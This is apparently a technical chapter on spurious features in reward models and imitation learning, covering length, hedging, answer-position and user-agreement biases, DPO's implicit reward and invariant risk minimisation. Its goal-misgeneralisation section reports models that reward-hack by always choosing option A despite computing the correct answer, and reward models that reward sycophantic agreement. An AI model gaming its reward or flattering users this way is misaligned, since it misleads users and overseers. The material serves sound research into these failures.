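In all these training sets, the cue accompanied its task every time, so the experiments measure whether a policy follows the cue or the instruction when both fit the training data. They also cover only two tasks at a time. A robot trained on thousands of tasks, where cues and tasks don't always match, may rely on the cue less.

### Length

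For language models, the broadest recent measurements come from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five openly available reward models. Four of them, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the research institute AllenAI, were close to the best on a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2. The fifth is an older model based on the DeBERTa network. None has more than about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger models.

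One experiment isolated the effect of length using school maths questions, whose answers are either right or wrong. For each question, a language model wrote a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct solution is padded.

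They also tested a correction. A reward model turns each response into a vector $\mathbf{h}$, a long list of numbers, and computes the reward from it. The average vector of the padded solutions minus that of the short ones, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents length. The correction removes that direction before the model computes the reward:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

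At $\alpha = 1$, the usual setting, nothing along $\mathbf{p}$ remains. The model needs no retraining.

| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

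DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. Its 83.7% result came entirely from length, and the correction reduced it to chance. The four newer models had the opposite bias and penalized padding, even when that meant ranking a wrong solution above a correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to prevent a preference for long answers. The correction closed most of the gap in three of the four models but had no significant effect on Skywork-Llama-8B.

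On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, the same four models tended to give higher rewards to longer responses, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This does not contradict the maths results, because longer responses to open questions may well be better, so the correlation mixes the effects of length and quality. The padding experiment changes length while keeping the answer the same. An engineer who looked only at the correlation would conclude that these models need a length penalty, but the experiment suggests the opposite.

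Human raters want longer answers to some extent. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a rule of preferring longer answers reproduces about 57% of human choices in two large datasets. This could be because people like length or because longer answers tend to be better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) separates these explanations by altering one feature of a response at a time and comparing the preferences of people and reward models. People and reward models differed substantially on length, and by more than 50% on jargon and vagueness. They differed by only about 15% on structure, such as lists, so a reward model that favours structured answers is mostly reproducing what raters want. Length is a spurious feature only to the extent that the reward for it exceeds the value of the added content.

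### Expressed uncertainty

Fein and colleagues isolated uncertainty by putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of an otherwise unchanged answer. They argue that a plain correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one, though they did not ask raters what they prefer. By this standard hedging is not spurious, because a good reward model should penalise it in correct answers and reward it in wrong ones, but a model that penalises hedging in both is at fault.

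All five reward models preferred answers without a hedge in most tests. Adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy in picking it over an unhedged wrong answer by 22.6 percentage points on average. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same answer without the hedge in only 0.7% of cases.

The correction reduced the average loss of accuracy to about zero, but it also weakened a preference worth keeping. On the maths questions that Skywork-Llama-8B judged correctly, it preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one every time before the correction and 60% of the time afterwards.

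A related test used labels of low, medium or high confidence and measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and the correctness of the answer. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, where the direction evidently carried information about correctness. Half-strength correction left the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged, so an engineer would have to tune the strength for each reward model.

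### Answer position

Position is the clearest spurious feature of the four, because the order of options in a multiple-choice question has no bearing on which is right. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option from A through to D and measured how much accuracy varied. On maths questions, the standard deviation across positions was 27.7 percentage points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the newer models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it was 5.3 or less for the newer models. When the options appeared in a sentence instead, DeBERTa favoured the last one and the others favoured the first.

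Although position is a simple feature, the correction only partly removed its effect. On maths questions, it cut DeBERTa's variation from 27.7 points to 4.3, but it cut Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's only from 17.2 to 16.0 and did not improve Skywork-Llama-8B's.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Fein and colleagues tested reward models for one form of it by adding a line to each question in which the user suggests an answer. They used only questions on which the model had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion, so an inability to identify the correct answer does not explain a later switch. When the suggestion was wrong, the models switched to it in 24% of cases (Skywork-Qwen-8B) to 63% (DeBERTa). AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, did so in 58%.

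Raters seem to prefer responses that agree with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier research which found that a match with the user's beliefs is among the features that best predict human preference. Agreement is often appropriate because users are often right, but it is harmful when they are wrong, so a correction for this preference would have to distinguish the two cases.

The correction failed to do this. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%. On questions the model had got wrong by itself, agreement with correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%. In other tests, agreement with wrong suggestions usually fell, but agreement with correct ones tended to fall too, often by more.

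Fein and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on the reward models' internal vectors. In the four newer models, the classifiers separated long answers from short ones almost perfectly. They were much worse at distinguishing agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that removing one direction affects both kinds of agreement because the vectors barely distinguish them.

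### From a sensitive score to bad behaviour

None of these measurements involves a policy trained on the rewards. A reward model may score padded answers incorrectly, but this does no damage if no policy produces such answers.

*One Bias After Another* tests reward models with best-of-64 selection, in which a language model writes 64 answers to each question and the reward model picks one. On 807 maths questions, length had almost no effect on how the four newer reward models ranked the answers, and removing the length direction changed the accuracy of their chosen answers by at most 0.2 percentage points. DeBERTa did favour longer answers, and removing the length direction raised its accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%. Length mattered little for AllenAI-Llama-8B here, even though it had lost 25 points when correct answers were padded, probably because few of the 64 answers were as long-winded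 as the padded ones.

Reinforcement learning searches much further than 64 samples, so this result does not rule out problems with the newer models. The small robots in earlier experiments found situations where they could pursue a tiny error in the reward instead of the intended goal. For language models, *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data, and its own results indicate that correcting one bias can strengthen another. Measuring how much harm a given sensitivity does requires training a policy and examining what it writes.

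### Traces of the model that wrote the answer

Language models now write many of the responses in preference datasets, and each tends to use particular wording and layout. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text typical of particular language models. They measured how much more probable a response is under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. These are only correlations, so text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may simply be better.

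The problem is sharper when the same two models write every pair. Some developers save the cost of a judge by taking one response from a large model and one from a smaller relative, and labelling the large model's response as preferred. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single habit then predicts the label. If the large model shows the habit in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the small one in a share $p_r$, guessing from the habit alone is right with probability

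$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

Suppose the preferred response in each pair always comes from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the small one in 30%, a reward model can pick the preferred response 75% of the time by choosing the one with bullet points, and choosing at random when both or neither have them. More data from the same two models won't change this figure. Using responses from many models helps if the preferred response sometimes comes from the model that uses fewer bullet points.

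When Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B generated the responses, the preferred response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models and a judge. Pairs from the Olmo 2 family had no such difference in length, but Curci and colleagues could still separate preferred from rejected responses to maths questions using only formatting, such as bold type and hash signs. A simple classifier scored 83% for one pair of models, where guessing would score 50%, and 100% for another pair chosen as an extreme case.

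No human rated these pairs, so we cannot tell from the labels whether anyone likes the formatting. The formatting is spurious if the engineer wants the policy to learn only correctness, but harmless or even useful if the engineer also wants the large model's style.

Here the researchers trained policies, using a version of DPO that adjusts for length. The implicit reward ranked the training pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often with two writers than with many writers and a judge. But on benchmarks, a small Olmo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the judged dataset and lost 0.1 from the two-writer datasets. A wide gap in quality between the two writers could also make their pairs easier to rank, but it would not explain why the policy learned so little that was useful.

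Curci and colleagues could not remove the formatting cues directly, because the cues vary from subject to subject. Instead, they drew responses from nine models, still without a judge. This raised the average benchmark gain for three of four trained models compared with the average two-writer dataset. Gemma2-2B's gain, for example, rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, did not improve on average. All results stayed well below those with the judged dataset, so traces of the writer probably explain only part of the shortfall.

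## Why does the same failure appear in imitation and in reward learning?

Chen and colleagues describe confusion in reward models as essentially causal confusion that occurs during reward learning. On this view, a policy that copies its last action and a reward model that overvalues length have the same kind of fault, even though the policy acts and the reward model only assigns scores. The argument for this view has three steps.

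Imitation learning and reward learning both fit human choices recorded while someone or something other than the learner was acting. The expert's driving determines which situations a cloned policy sees in training, and an earlier policy usually generates the responses that raters compare. Some correlations in the data, such as the one between the brake light and the brake pedal, come from how the expert or the earlier policy behaved.

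Engineers judge both imitation policies and reward models on held-out choices from the same source as the training data, where spurious correlations still hold. De Haan and colleagues point out that relying on a correlate is harmless as long as the inputs in use follow the training distribution, because the correlate still predicts well.

In both cases, however, the learned model affects the data it later receives, the imitator through its own actions and the reward model through the policy trained on its scores. Both therefore help create the situations in which they fail, whereas a classifier that fails on a picture of a cow on a beach played no part in producing that picture.

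### A demonstration as a comparison

The likeness is also mathematical. A log-linear policy describes each action $a$ in a situation $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, multiplies them by weights $\theta$ to get a score, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top \phi(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta^\top \phi(s,a')}}$$

If the only possible actions are $a$ and $b$, this simplifies to

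$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top[\phi(s,a) - \phi(s,b)]\big)$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\theta^\top\phi$ as the reward. The cloning loss for a demonstration of $a$ therefore equals the preference loss for a pair in which $a$ beat $b$. A recording of a driver braking works as a vote for braking over not braking.

The brake light then has the same role as length in preference data. Suppose one feature is 1 if an action agrees with the light and 0 otherwise. In the invented recordings of 1,000 moments, the driver's action agrees with the light at 980 and disagrees at 20, so the feature's average is 0.96 higher for chosen actions than for rejected ones. This is the mean difference that gives a spurious feature its weight in DPO. A policy with no other feature would learn a weight of $\ln(980/20) \approx 3.9$ and give 98% probability to the action that agrees with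 the light.

Real machines have more than two actions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, cover that case by treating all human feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\Pr(c \mid \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{k\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{k\, r(c')}}$$

The constant $k$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In a comparison, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the two trajectories shown, and in a demonstration it contains every trajectory the person could have produced. The formula also covers a person who switches a robot off, since they chose that over letting it continue.

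The odds between any two options still depend only on the difference in their rewards. But a demonstration is not equivalent to a set of independent pairwise comparisons. If three options are equally good, the formula gives each a probability of 1/3, while the probability that an option wins two independent comparisons is only 1/4.

### When one model is both policy and reward

In DPO the two methods meet in a single network. For a log-linear policy, Moya and colleagues write the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses as

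$$\beta\,(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})^\top\,[\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)]$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the weights of the reference policy. If the reference policy treats all responses alike and $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is exactly the cloning loss for two actions. Any weight that training adds to length then has two effects: the policy writes longer answers, and its implicit reward ranks longer answers higher.

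Language models trained by RLHF usually go through both kinds of learning in turn. Developers first fine-tune the model on written answers, which is behavioural cloning of text, and then optimise it against a reward model, with the cloned model as the reference. If the reward is $w^\top\phi$ in the same features, the standard RLHF solution has the weights

$$\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{w}{\beta}$$

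A spurious habit from the cloning stage therefore stays in the policy, which also gains the reward model's spurious weight divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward weight of 0.47 on length adds 4.7 to the policy's weight on length.

Two models trained with the same loss can rely on different features. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit rewards and ordinary reward models from the same six language models, with the same preference pairs and loss. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal summary of the response, while an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the specific words. When the team paraphrased or translated the test responses, the implicit rewards generally ranked them less accurately than the ordinary reward models did. On maths and code, the implicit rewards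 did as well or better. According to Razin and colleagues, training that raises the implicit reward of one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged, or even lower it. Wording is thus a stronger spurious feature in DPO, which trains an implicit reward, than in ordinary reward modelling.

They also trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. The implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model could not write a single valid route. This can happen because the implicit reward depends on how much more likely training has made a response, rather than on how likely it is. If training makes a correct route 100 times as likely, from one in a billion to one in ten million, its reward is high but the policy still almost never writes it. How well a DPO model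 ranks responses is therefore a poor predictor of what it will write.

### Where the equivalence stops

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, derive the link from the other direction. They start by cloning the responses raters preferred, using a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}$, whose normalising constant sums over every possible response. When they replace this sum with an average over only the preferred and rejected responses, the cloning loss becomes exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. They conclude that RLHF is a form of imitation learning.

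The conclusion is right about the reward model's loss but too strong for the final policy. Suppose the reference policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise, and the excellent answer's reward is higher by 5. Raters see the excellent answer in about 2% of pairs and nearly always choose it, so a perfect imitator of the chosen responses would write it about 2% of the time. RLHF with $\beta = 1$ produces it 60% of the time. Choosing the better of two samples can at most double how often a response appears, while optimisation can multiply it by any factor. This is useful when the reward is right, but optimisation amplifies a spurious feature just as readily when the reward favours it.

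Another problem is that demonstrations don't record which alternatives the demonstrator considered, whereas raters comparing two responses see both. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packaging catches their eye and they don't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs wrongly concludes that people like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

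In simulated grids with lava, Freedman and colleagues measured how much a robot loses when it infers the reward from a demonstration but is wrong about the options the demonstrator had. The median loss was zero for every kind of wrong assumption they tested, because the robot's beliefs often did not shift enough to change its best route. Bad cases were rare but severe. In the worst of them, the robot mistook the demonstration for the worst possible one and moved towards the opposite of the true reward. Plain cloning avoids this inference because it only has to predict the action, but it also doesn't explain why the demonstrator chose that action.

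Finally, drivers brake because of what would happen later, so the score that a cloned policy gives an action corresponds more closely to the total reward they expect from then on, called the Q-value, than to the reward for that moment. Jeon and colleagues mention this Q-value variant of their formula. Like a Bradley-Terry reward, the score is fixed only up to a constant for each situation, so a cloned policy can represent that braking is better than accelerating in front of a pedestrian, but not that a clear road is better than a blocked one.

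### The imitator in use

The effect of feedback is easy to calculate in the linear driving model. In the noisiest case, least squares gave the hazard a weight of 1/11 (0.09) and the gauge a weight of 10/11 (0.91). In the recordings, the gauge showed the driver's present braking. Once the policy does the braking, the gauge can show only what the policy did one step earlier.

Suppose a hazard appears that calls for a braking force of 1 and stays constant, the brake starts released and the gauge has no error. The force $x_t$ after $t$ steps is then

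$$x_t = \tfrac{1}{11} + \tfrac{10}{11}\,x_{t-1} = 1 - \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^t$$

| Steps after the hazard appears | Share of the right force |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 7 | 49% |
| 24 | 90% |

While the force builds up, the policy loses as much braking as it would by waiting ten steps and then braking fully.

A faulty gauge does more harm. If it always reads 0.1 too high, each prediction is off by only 0.09. But the policy brakes harder in response, which raises the next reading, and this feedback multiplies the error by eleven, so the force settles at 2 instead of 1. A held-out test cannot detect this because its gauge always shows the expert's braking, regardless of what the policy last predicted.

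### The reward model in use

The reward model with a noisy reading of quality had a weight of 0.42 on quality and 0.47 on length. A policy that gives up one unit of quality for one unit of length therefore raises its learned reward by about 0.05, even though the label measured only quality. Because the reward is linear, every further trade raises it by the same amount, so ten trades raise it by about 0.5 while quality falls by ten units.

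Whether a policy makes this trade depends on which answers it can reach. Suppose the reference policy's answers follow the same bell-shaped distribution as the training answers, with a correlation of 0.8 between quality and length. For $\beta = 1$, the standard RLHF solution raises average quality by 0.79 and average length by 0.80. A reward equal to quality would have raised average quality by 1. Mild optimisation of a badly weighted reward therefore still gives most of the benefit, because longer answers in this distribution are better on average.

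The calculation assumes that they stay better however far the policy moves from the reference policy. A weaker penalty lets the policy produce answers that the reference policy almost never writes, such as padded ones. The assumption fails for those answers, much as the link between speed and reward failed for the spinning robot arm.

### How the two failures differ

The two calculations show different ways of leaving the training data. The braking policy drifts because its errors change its observations, which can lead to more errors. Nothing in the system selects for errors, though, so the policy may be lucky and stay near the expert's path. An optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, so it moves towards inputs that the reward model overrates. A stronger optimiser can make the effects of a reward model's fault worse, while an imitator's weights are fixed once training ends and the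 damage depends on how its surroundings react.

Spurious features also tend to have different origins in the two settings. In imitation, every long recording contains traces of the expert's earlier actions, even if the data collection was flawless. In reward learning, a single comparison between two finished answers has no such history, so its spurious features come mostly from the habits of raters and from the models that wrote the answers. The division is not strict. The robots that identified their task from the camera angle relied on a cue that came from the recording habits of the laboratories, which resembles a writer's formatting more than a brake light.

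Imitation and reward learning also require different evidence to call a feature spurious. Rewiring the brake light would settle whether the light is spurious, but padding an answer shows only whether length affects the rating, and someone still has to decide whether the policy should satisfy that preference. Cloning requires no such decision as long as the aim is to do what the expert did. It does require one when an engineer wants a car that drives better than the people in the recordings, because some real causes of their actions, such as impatience, are then unwanted too.

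### When the reward is correct

Goal misgeneralisation is closely related to both failures. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a case where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning in CoinRun, a video game where it has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and only the coin gave a reward. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

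The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, so the fault cannot lie in a reward model. Tien and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can fail through spurious correlations even when the learned reward is perfect. Scoring the bad behaviour with the reward used in training shows whether the policy or the reward is at fault. The CoinRun agent scores badly when it misses the coin, whereas the feeding robot scored well when it moved the spoon past the patient's mouth, so the robot's learned reward was wrong.

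The underlying problem is still a lack of overlap. "Reach the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward in every training level, so the reward gives no basis for choosing between them. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. A little variety is not always enough, though. In a maze variant, the agent kept using location as a proxy even when the goal's position varied within a fairly large corner region.

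Goal misgeneralization can also occur without reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) extends the definition to any learning system that remains capable of the intended task but behaves as if it had another goal. Causal confusion can lead a robot trained by behavioral cloning to neatly pick up the can when told to move the spoon, or lead a car to never move. The robot meets this definition, but the car probably does not, because it shows no skill at anything.

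In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the agent caused the change that revealed it had learned the wrong goal. It moved around a grid with apples, which gave reward, monsters, which took reward away, and shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. The team trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. In longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen grids without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone. As with an imitator, the agent's good early performance led it into situations its training data didn't cover.

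The same failure occurs in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for choosing the right option, which was always A. They then tested the models with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and was right 26% of the time, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, while the larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of theirs. One of those Qwen models is smaller than the Llama model, so size alone does not explain the difference.

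Some models worked out the correct number and then chose A, so they had kept the skill, as in CoinRun, but had the wrong goal. A language model acting as judge found this in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test answers, while a simple check for the correct number found it in 19%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures were 6% or less after training on shuffled options. Further training on shuffled options helped unevenly. After 200 extra steps, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of 50 general-knowledge questions.

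When several goals fit an agent's training, it is hard to predict which one the agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 agents in similar mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Both groups used image-processing networks, so the preference must depend on details such as the particular shapes, colours and training set-up.

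Brown and Young also trained agents on one goal and then another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first goal, even when those features played no part in the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second goal's new features. These agents are tiny compared with language models, but the finding suggests that a correct reward late in training may not erase a spurious goal learned earlier.

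The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which developers give a model an imperfect proxy for what they want. A misidentified reward belongs to both categories, because the reward model generalises incorrectly from correct labels and the policy is then trained on the misspecified goal that results.

This double role limits which remedies carry over. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents in situations where pursuing the proxy does not achieve the true goal, and assumes that the reward is reliable there. The game supplies such a reward in CoinRun, but a reward model fitted to human preferences is least reliable in these situations because its training data lacked them.

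## Can comparing several environments reveal which features to trust?

Training data often come from several sources, such as different cities, laboratories or groups of raters. Engineers usually shuffle them together so that the training and test data look alike. *Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that shuffling destroys useful information, because a spurious correlation often differs in strength between sources while the causal relation stays the same. For example, if 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass differs between the countries, but cows have the same shape in both.

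Researchers call each such source an environment. The invariance principle is to trust a set of features only if its relation to the label is the same in every environment. An engineer can apply it without suspecting the grass in advance, as long as they record where each photograph came from.

### One slope that does not change

The driver with the hazard and the gauge shows how the comparison works. Suppose one set of recordings has $v = 10$, so the driver often brakes for reasons the camera misses, and another has $v = 0.1$. Least squares, fitted separately in each environment, gives these weights:

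| Inputs | $v = 10$ | $v = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard alone | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge alone | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.09 hazard, 0.91 gauge | 0.91 hazard, 0.09 gauge |

The driver responds to a visible hazard the same way in both environments, so the slope on the hazard stays at 1. The slope on the gauge is $2v/(2v+1)$, which is smaller when braking varies less, because a high reading then reflects more gauge error and less hard braking.

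The bottom row shows why the principle applies to sets of features. The hazard's weight changes between environments once the gauge is included, so an engineer who checked only that row might reject the hazard too. Using no features also passes the test, because the average braking is zero in both environments, but it predicts nothing, so a useful method has to look for features that are both invariant and predictive.

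Pooling equal amounts of the two datasets gives the same weights as a single environment with $v = 5.05$, which are 0.17 on the hazard and 0.83 on the gauge. In the noisy environment, this predictor has a squared error of 0.97, compared with 10 for a predictor that uses only the hazard. Accepting that much more error for the sake of invariance makes sense only if the gauge may no longer work as it did in the recordings. If the gauge sticks at 100, the pooled predictor is off by about 83, while the hazard-only predictor is unaffected.

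### What has to vary and what has to stay fixed

*Invariant Risk Minimization* allows environments to differ in almost anything except how the label's average value depends on the label's direct causes. The amount of noise in the label may also vary within limits. Under these conditions, a predictor is invariant across all possible environments exactly when it uses only the label's direct causes.

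The environments must also differ in their spurious correlations but share the same causal relation. Two random halves of one dataset have the same correlations, so comparing them reveals nothing. Sorting the data by an effect of the label can even make the causal relation differ between environments. If an engineer put all moments with a high gauge reading into one environment, it would contain most of the moments when the driver braked for a horn. The same visible hazard would then coincide with harder braking in that environment than in the other.

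Some spurious correlations hardly vary between environments. In the traffic-light example, with 30 seconds of waiting and 30 of driving, copying the previous action is right on 99.8% of frames. In another town, where both phases last 10 seconds, it is right on 99.5%, so comparing the two towns gives very little evidence against copying.

### Turning the principle into a training objective

An older method, invariant causal prediction, searches for a subset of the input variables that predicts the label in the same way everywhere. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and for images the variables are pixels, which are not plausible causes of anything the driver does. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead trains a network $\Phi$ to turn the input into a representation, with a predictor $w$ on top:

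$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Minimizing the sum favors accurate predictions. The constraint requires that refitting $w$ to any one environment would not reduce the loss there, so the representation must have the same best predictor in every environment.

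Checking the constraint takes a separate optimisation for each environment, which makes the problem very hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

Now $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies every prediction. The derivative measures whether scaling all predictions in one environment up or down would reduce the loss there. If it would, the predictor is not optimal for that environment and incurs a penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy, and at $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary training on pooled data.

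The pooled predictor for the driver fails this check. In the noisy environment, the best multiplier for its predictions is 1.04, while in the quiet one it is 0.21. For the hazard alone, the best multiplier is 1 in both, so the penalty is zero. More generally, a predictor with weight $a$ on the hazard and $b$ on the gauge has no penalty in an environment if

$$v\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0$$

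This can hold for two different values of $v$ only if the bracket and $b^2$ are both zero. The weight on the gauge must then be 0, and the weight on the hazard must be 0 or 1. The loss term is lower at 1, so two environments are enough in this example.

Minimising the loss in the worst environment would still rely on the gauge. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that, under standard conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the environments' losses. Minimising any such average by least squares gives the gauge a nonzero coefficient.

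The same work tests IRMv1 on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell low-valued digits from high-valued ones. The researchers flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

| Training method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
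|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 performs almost as well as the network that never saw colour, without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. But it loses almost 17 points of accuracy in the training environments, so an engineer who chose a model by testing on held-out data from those environments would reject it.

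### How many environments are enough?

*Invariant Risk Minimization* proves a guarantee for linear models, but the number of environments required grows with the number of input variables. With 100 input variables and a representation that keeps 10 dimensions, the theorem requires about 100 sufficiently different environments. In the paper's experiments, two or three were often enough.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show exactly how many environments IRM needs in their classification model, which has stable and varying features. If the observations are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than varying features, apart from degenerate cases. With an equal number of environments or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss uses the varying features, even with unlimited data.

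Suppose a classifier has to recognise good answers on two websites, using one causal feature, correctness, and two spurious ones, length and formatting. Each feature has variance 1 around these averages for good answers, and bad answers have the opposite averages:

| | Correctness | Length | Formatting | Length plus formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First website | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second website | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
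| New website | 1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |

Length and formatting each vary between the first two websites, but their sum has the same relation to quality on both, so IRM cannot distinguish the sum from a real cause. A predictor that uses correctness alone classifies 84% of answers accurately, and one that also uses the sum classifies 99.9% accurately, so the objective favours the second. On the new website, the second predictor is right 1% of the time. Training on a third website would reveal that the sum is spurious, unless that website's averages for length and formatting also added up to 4. But if text had 1,000 such features, an engineer would need at least 1,001 websites.

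When the observations are a non-linear mixture, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can appear invariant when it is not. Their predictor uses only the causal features on inputs that resemble a training environment, and all features on other inputs. Few training examples are of the second kind, so the invariance penalty is tiny. In one case covered by the theorem, with 1,000 spurious features, this predictor differs from the ideal one on fewer than one training example in ten trillion. But in a new environment far enough from the training environments, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on nearly every input, and if the spurious correlations reverse, it can be wrong almost every time.

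The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction also depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. Rosenfeld and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that if the training environments covered all the possibilities, ordinary training should do just as well. They also extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

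### A wrong predictor that passes the check

The gap between the full objective and IRMv1 causes a different failure. Kamath and colleagues reduce the coloured digits to two signals, digit and colour, each of which points to a label of $+1$ or $-1$. In their counterexample, the digit is right 90% of the time, and the colour is right 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. The table shows the average label, and what each method predicts, when the digit points to $+1$:

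| | Colour agrees with digit | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Average label, first environment | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Average label, second environment | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 |

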